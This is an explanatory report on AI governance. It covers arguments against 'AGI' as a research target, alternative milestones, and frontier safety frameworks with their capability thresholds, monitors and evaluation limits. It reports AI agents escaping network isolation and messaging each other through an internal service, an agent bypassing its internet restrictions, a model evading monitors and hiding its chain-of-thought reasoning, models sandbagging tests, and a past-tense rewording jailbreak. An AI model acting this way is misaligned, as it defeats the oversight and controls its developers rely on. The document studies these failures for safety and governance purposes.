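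In the fourth, the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value. Something similar could happen in alignment, since Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that fit easily into how companies already train models. They acknowledge this and think others should also invest in slower, more theoretical work. The best general reply is that a goal adopted for poor reasons can still be a good one. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention, but it turned out to be well worth pursuing.

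The fifth trap, "generality debt", is probably the most important for safety. Developers who promise that a system will be able to do anything can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but they can't easily test a system under standard operating conditions if it has none. The reply is that companies have already sold general systems to hundreds of millions of people. More specific goals might improve what developers build next, but safety researchers also have to study the systems that exist, and to do that they need some way of talking about generality.

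The last trap is excluding people and disciplines from setting research goals. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who once worked on assistive technology, told Hendrix that such work requires careful thought about what would help its users, and that the pursuit of AGI sidelines this thinking. In alignment, few people outside the largest companies can experiment on the most capable models, but this is mainly because the models are expensive and secret, which renaming them would not change.

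Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. They think it wouldn't, because people usually want AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to have many specific goals. They accept that a strong consensus may sometimes be crucial, as with climate change. Alignment researchers could reasonably claim the same exception for preventing a catastrophe, and they can prepare for AGI without wanting it. The unifying goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is at least as vague as AGI.

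### General ability without a general system

The argument so far rests on the assumption that there is a single system to align. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. One service could be developing new services, and a collection that included it could eventually do almost anything people asked, even if no single system in it had general ability. Drexler summarised the idea as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI" in a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019).

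Drexler's main example is a superhuman translation system. It might have extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its only task would be to translate text, and acquiring money or resisting shutdown would only slow it down. He concludes that great ability doesn't by itself lead a system to seek power, and that power is mainly useful for goals with no limit in scope or time. Under his proposal, developers have to keep each AI service to its limited task, and people have to supervise the process that creates new services. Other services would help them by criticising designs, testing products and predicting what people would disapprove of.

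Drexler doesn't think this makes AI safe. Criminals could use the services, and competition might lead a group of systems to behave strategically even if nobody designed them as agents. People will also want some systems that plan and act in the world, so he would continue research on agents to find out which combinations of design and task are dangerous.

His claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up less well. One large language model now provides many of the services he expected to come from separate systems, and companies sell agents that work for hours on whatever tasks customers give them. But his distinction between ability and long-term goals doesn't depend on that prediction. It supports testing systems for the properties that make deception possible instead of inferring danger from the range of tasks they can do.

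*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, considers a less orderly version of the same idea. It suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. Suppose someone wants a financial report. One agent breaks up the job, a second finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trends, and the first writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. If agents can find and pay one another easily, the network might eventually be able to do any task that people routinely do.

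If so, aligning each agent would not be enough. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. Each algorithm may be doing exactly what its owner wants while customers pay too much. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this general difficulty as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in DeepMind's plan against misuse. If a dangerous ability came from several components that were each easy to copy, safeguards on one of them would achieve little, because a criminal could rebuild that component without the safeguards.

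Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also regulate the market in which agents deal with one another. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved harmfully. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged. Tomašev and colleagues think such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than an AGI's internal reasoning. But safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Agents might also make too many decisions for people to check.

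A patchwork AGI might also have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can, over enough fields to count as general intelligence, which again requires deciding how many fields are enough. Most of their safeguards don't depend on the answer. They say market incentives would be useful below the level of AGI, and the pricing algorithms, which can only set prices, are well below it.

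### More specific milestones

If researchers stop saying AGI, they will still need names for the changes they expect. Toner thinks people mostly use the term either to predict a fundamental change at a certain point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first use, she recommends naming the milestone and explaining why it would bring the change. The table adds "transformative AI" and "powerful AI" to her suggestions.

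| Term | What it predicts | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A very large change in the economy or society | How large, and how much of it AI caused |
| Powerful AI | Much faster progress in science and medicine | Which abilities count, as with AGI |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive and lasting job losses | Which new tasks, and with what tools |
| Fully automated AI research | A possible runaway acceleration in AI progress | Which human decisions may remain |
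| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could dispense with people | How long it must survive alone |
| AI with moral status | A change in how people ought to treat AI | What would count as evidence |
| Superintelligence | AI far beyond today's | How far, and in which fields |

"Transformative AI" and "powerful AI" are not much clearer than AGI. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, calls transformative AI "a bit fuzzy" because the term refers to effects instead of abilities. The advantage of defining it by effects is that a company can't bring them about by announcing them, but a warning that comes after the economy has changed is not much use. "Powerful AI", Dario Amodei's term, refers to a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on long tasks. This is more vivid than most definitions of AGI, but an uneven system could meet only part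 of it and start the same arguments about whether it qualifies.

Fully automated AI research is more promising because the predicted consequence depends on the milestone in a way that people can work out. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

1/(1 − *f*)

times as fast. Automating 90 per cent of the work makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times as fast. Real research is messier, since experiments also take computing time, but the formula shows why the last few human tasks could matter so much. People will still argue about whether research is "fully" automated if, say, staff choose which projects to fund. They can settle much of the argument by finding out what the staff still do and how much it slows things down.

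Self-sufficiency also has a clear meaning. A self-sufficient AI could keep itself supplied with electricity, chips and everything else it needed if people stopped helping. Surviving for a decade would be much harder than surviving for a month, because the AI would have to replace worn-out factories, but a definition can specify the length of time. Reaching this milestone would be a poor warning, because people might have little power left to respond by then. The concept is more useful for explaining why an AI that still depends on people has a reason not to get rid of them.

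Toner acknowledges that "superintelligence" is as fuzzy as "AGI", but thinks it is still distant enough to indicate a direction. That may soon change, since the ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar already covers some systems that only match people. *Four Phases of AGI* defines superintelligence more firmly, as AI that would certainly defeat humanity in a struggle for power, but testing whether a system meets that definition would be too dangerous.

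All these terms will probably become less clear as AI approaches the milestones they describe. This should cause less confusion for a milestone with one stated consequence, because people who disagree about the label can still ask whether the consequence is near. When two people predict AGI, one may be predicting unemployment and the other the end of human control, and evidence about one outcome may have little bearing on the other.

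### The case for keeping the word

*Four Phases of AGI* keeps the term AGI but divides it into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent phases. The first brings risks such as bias and fraud, the second job losses and concentrated wealth, and the third a serious risk of losing control. People might still win in the third phase but would have no chance in the fourth. This division could show a minister who knows nothing about AI that today's problems and the more extreme predictions may belong to one trend. But the phases suit systems whose abilities rise together. A system with uneven abilities can bring a third-phase risk before it reaches the second phase, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests.

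A better argument for the term AGI is that some dangers come from the breadth of an AI's abilities. Shah and colleagues point out that automation makes a person who wants to do harm less dependent on other people's help. Mark Gubrud had a similar worry about armies. A dictator with robot pilots still needs police officers, tax collectors and engineers, and any of these groups can refuse to cooperate. AI that can do one of their jobs removes one source of resistance, but the dictator needs their cooperation until AI can do nearly all of them.

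People who test only for particular dangerous abilities could easily miss the danger of one owner being able to automate everything at once. Collecting taxes and repairing power lines are not alarming skills, so testing for either would not reveal it. The term "AGI" at least directs attention to this danger. Newcomers and research funders are also more likely to have heard of AGI than of goal misgeneralisation, so the term can help them find the field.

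The concept of AGI can also attract money to weak projects because, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn, people can project almost any hope or fear onto it when they ask for resources. A funder can guard against this by asking each applicant which property of an AI system their project studies. An applicant studying whether models can tell when they are being tested can name that property and still use "AGI safety" in the project's title.

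## How do thresholds on dangerous capabilities work, and what have they done?

A model could help someone attack a power station without being AGI, so the largest AI developers have tied many of their safety rules to particular abilities instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability in one domain, such as cyberattack, at which a developer has to put safeguards in place. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of its thresholds, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

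The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls the idea behind these thresholds "responsible capability scaling". A developer decides in advance which levels of risk matter, commits to specific safeguards at each level, and is prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards aren't ready.

### From a route to harm to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could cause serious harm and what stops them now. Many people have a science degree, for example, but very few of them could produce a biological weapon, because they lack the practical expertise. An AI model that supplied that expertise would remove the obstacle.

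The developer then describes the ability that would make this route possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model with extensive knowledge of biology could still fall below this threshold if it didn't give such people significant help.

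Letting volunteers try to build a weapon would be unsafe, so testers use substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless exercises that people attempt with and without the model's help. A poor result may only mean that the testers used the model badly, so developers also try to draw out everything it can do. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists this practice in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as one of the features that developers' policies share, along with timetables for testing and conditions for halting development.

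Developers also want warning before a model reaches the threshold, because it may improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, and one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it could not yet predict the size of a buffer with confidence.

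If the model has the ability, the safeguards have to close the route to harm that the developer started with. An attacker might ask for help through the ordinary product, where filters can detect and block the request. But someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run a private copy without filters. Anthropic therefore uses both filters and security against theft.

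Someone also has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's management then decides, and the safety committee of the nonprofit's board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide together.

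When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is, decision-makers can either wait for proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards or add them unless they can show that it isn't. Anthropic took the second, more cautious course with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as did OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

### Three companies' thresholds

All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that does AI research. They differ more on cyberattacks and on whether to include dangers that come from the model itself.

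| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattack | High and Critical levels | No threshold | One critical level |
| AI research | High and Critical levels | One threshold | Separate levels for speeding up research and automating it |
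| Other thresholds | None | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Harmful manipulation, and reasoning that could help a model escape control |

OpenAI rates a model High for cyberattack capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach the Critical level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end.

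OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires adequate safeguards during development, even if it never intends to sell the model, because a model that can break into well-defended computers might do so from inside the company.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for cyberattack if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. When its Gemini 2.5 Pro model set off an early warning for cyberattack in 2025, the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

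Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold. Anthropic reserves the policy for the catastrophic risks it considers most important and covers other misuse, including hacking, in its ordinary terms of use.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately capable of pursuing goals and deceiving people, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to AI systems inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

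The thresholds for automated AI research come closest in these frameworks to defining AGI, because they also compare a system with human workers. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time comparable progress took in 2024.

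A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for automation if it can do all the work of any team at Google that is improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold is broader in that a model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, but the model may cost up to five times as much as they do.

A model can also reach Anthropic's threshold by speeding up progress in AI. Anthropic must see or expect progress at twice the normal rate and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Automation must be a plausible main cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

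Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may not double the rate of progress.

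At this threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, and test systematically whether its models behave as intended. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. A developer should argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

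### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI had originally rated models at four levels, from Low to Critical, but kept only High and Critical in the new version.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks. Under the first version, a model would have been rated Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI said the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, Zvi Mowshowitz called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but didn't think this excused OpenAI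 from dealing with its share.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In April 2026, it added another kind of threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, in some of its domains. OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with the law. That framework also covers cyberattack, weapons and loss of control.

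The most disputed revision concerned what a company should do if its competitors are less careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment applied whatever other developers did, until Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, where nobody can get a good result by acting well alone. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world might end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

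The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development or release in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

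In return, it took on new duties to publish information. It sets public safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. At least one outside expert must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves important evidence out of the public version.

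*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports and roadmaps but points out that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises it won't keep, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

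Both sides may be right, since people can rely on a promise that is unwise to keep. OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

Anthropic has also become less specific about safeguards for future models. Earlier editions of its policy listed the controls that each level of ability would require. It now considers such lists too rigid and asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It has also reworded the threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. Under the July version, steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants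 the threshold to mark the start of AI rapidly improving AI, and says this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its third AI Safety Level, a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. The level was meant for models that could help people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 had it.

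As an immediate result, Anthropic added filters to Opus 4 aimed at a narrow range of weapons-related requests and protected the model's weights more strictly, but it still released the model. These protections have lasted, since the 2026 policy commits Anthropic to keeping them at least as strong. They now include access for trusted users whose legitimate work the filters would otherwise block, and payments to people who find ways round the filters.

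Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that the third level's security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft by one of a few employees.

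The threshold for AI research had a different effect in February 2026, when it led Anthropic to publish a safety report on a model that had officially not reached it. If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the policy then in force required Anthropic to identify the main dangers of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

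### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also took precautions before it was sure that a threshold applied. In June 2025 it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level for biology. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) reported in December that the company was making similar plans for new models while strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattack.

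The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how agents meant to be isolated from one another left messages in an internal service for managing software components and reached the internet through it. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and two outside research groups published their own investigations.

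Astra was not involved in the break-in, which was still recent when OpenAI tested the model. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors already had to check training and testing that involved tools. OpenAI extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

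OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

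By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was on hold too, and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the break-in and the evidence about Astra, so the threshold was not the only cause. The extra monitoring and the strictest security rules for Astra followed more directly from the threshold.

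OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company now believed Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Astra did very well on automated tests. In assessments led by human experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI prepared for both misuse and misalignment. To guard against misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with requests designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against misalignment, OpenAI trained Astra to stay within the limits of its task and tested whether it would attack the surrounding computer systems when the task was very hard or impossible. Astra never tried to do this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual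 safeguards, tried in about half the tests.

OpenAI also added monitoring to the version of Astra it sells, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. The testers were deliberately pushing the model to misbehave, but the results still show a weakness in one of the main safeguards.

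OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough and began releasing Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era the same day. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to allow for more safety tests, but the company's announcements don't mention an earlier target date, so it is unclear how much the threshold delayed the release.

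At launch, ordinary customers could use Astra to review code for security flaws and help repair them, but it would refuse to write an example attack to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for this kind of advanced work and planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some businesses and public agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security.

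### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The agent's behaviour caused this pause, and no capability threshold was involved.

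OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It called this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

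In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a fuller system that includes safety cases. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, a frontier model passes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. Before a model moves to a new stage, reviewers assess it and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage because the dangers differ. During research, it doesn't yet trust a model to behave well, so it relies mainly on containment. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central control room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it. That doesn't include the time people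 need to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

OpenAI says that letting staff use a model changes the risk greatly, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The model must first pass tests of whether it respects security restrictions and whether people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of real programming work to see how the model would have behaved. Once staff start using the model, OpenAI watches especially for attempts to send confidential information outside the company.

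Before release to customers, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes the results, and outside organisations also test the most capable models. Investigators then look for misuse across several accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at any stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. Capability thresholds still help determine which safeguards a model needs, but a frontier model has to pass a review before each new stage even if it has crossed no threshold.

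## Do capability thresholds avoid the problems that AGI has?

The main advantage of a capability threshold over an AGI threshold is that a regulator can find out whether a model helps people make weapons without deciding whether it can also do unrelated work, such as accounting. But someone still has to decide how much help is too much, test for it and act on the result, and each of these has proved difficult.

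### How much help is "significant"?

Anthropic's threshold for weapons applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 per cent to 2, it doubles the chance but adds only one percentage point, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that help is significant.

Most companies use wording like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scoring involves judgement and covers what companies have written, not what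 they do. It also applies the standards of old industries to a very young one. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could already avoid some of the vagueness.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which it treats as a possible trigger for extra safeguards, from risk thresholds, which state how likely and severe a harm is allowed to be. A risk threshold might allow a one in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. That would be closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate such a probability for an AI model with much confidence.

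Researchers can put a number on "significant" by running a randomised trial. They might ask 100 volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory task, half with the model and half with only the internet. If 25 succeed with the model and 10 without it, the model has raised the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent. A company could announce beforehand that a rise of 20 percentage points would count as significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such trials may cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier, or reward fluent writing instead of skill. A trial with harmless bacteria might therefore leave out the step that stops real attackers.

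Even so, the disagreement about "significant" is narrower than the one about AGI. It is mostly about how large an improvement should count, while people who dispute AGI may disagree about whether to measure work, memory or speed of learning.

### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. According to a commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, and it is less confident than before in calling the risk low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

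METR, where Kinniment and colleagues work, has responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can still improve on tasks like these, but people have to mark them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) therefore treats agreement between markers as a basic requirement for a trustworthy score.

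Time horizons have no maximum, which makes them attractive as a basis for a threshold, but measurement error could put a model on the wrong side of it. Suppose a rule applied to any model that could complete tasks that take people 40 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 40 hours might therefore have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours.

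The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler's corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, a 2.3-fold error in a horizon amounts to about five months of progress. An error of that size is too large for deciding whether one model may go on sale this week, but it is far smaller than the 69-year gap between the median dates for two versions of human-level AI in the 2023 survey.

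### A low score can have several causes

Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Results on tests for dangerous abilities also depend on the harness, and an attacker is free to choose the better one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a rate of harmful behaviour always depends on how testers question the model, how they score its answers and which threat they have in mind, as well as on the model itself.

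Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is particularly sensitive to such choices. Bengio and colleagues report that results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. In some cases, testers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, the testers lacked skill or the model underperformed on purpose.

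A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, cites a finding that 27 per cent of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples, which are tasks chosen because they were easy to collect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a stricter standard for individual studies. For instance, researchers who claim to have found strategic deception should check that the model wasn't just telling users what they wanted to hear.

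Kearns thinks that psychologists' methods for checking validity could give people good reason to trust AI tests again. This seems most achievable where testers can observe the dangerous ability directly. When Astra broke into a well-protected browser, the test measured the ability itself rather than a proxy for it. Testers can't safely observe a novice making a biological weapon, so the validity of tests for biological weapons risk will remain harder to establish.

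### Why twenty failures prove so little

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9 per cent.

The same calculation gives the bounds for longer runs of failures. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts.

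| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A very low success rate may be enough for an attacker. If a model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, testers who try 100 times have a 37 per cent chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who tries 500 times has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. By contrast, testers need only one genuine success to establish that the model can do the task at all.

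Attacks with several steps complicate the calculation. Testers often start a model from a prepared position at each step, because it rarely gets through the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps and a model that fails ten times at each. They calculate how many more attempts an attacker could make before these results no longer show, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the chance of completing the task is below 1 per cent. The limit is up to 185 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but only 10 if the attacker keeps every completed step. A hacker who has got into one computer can often stay there while trying to reach the next, so the smaller number may be the relevant one.

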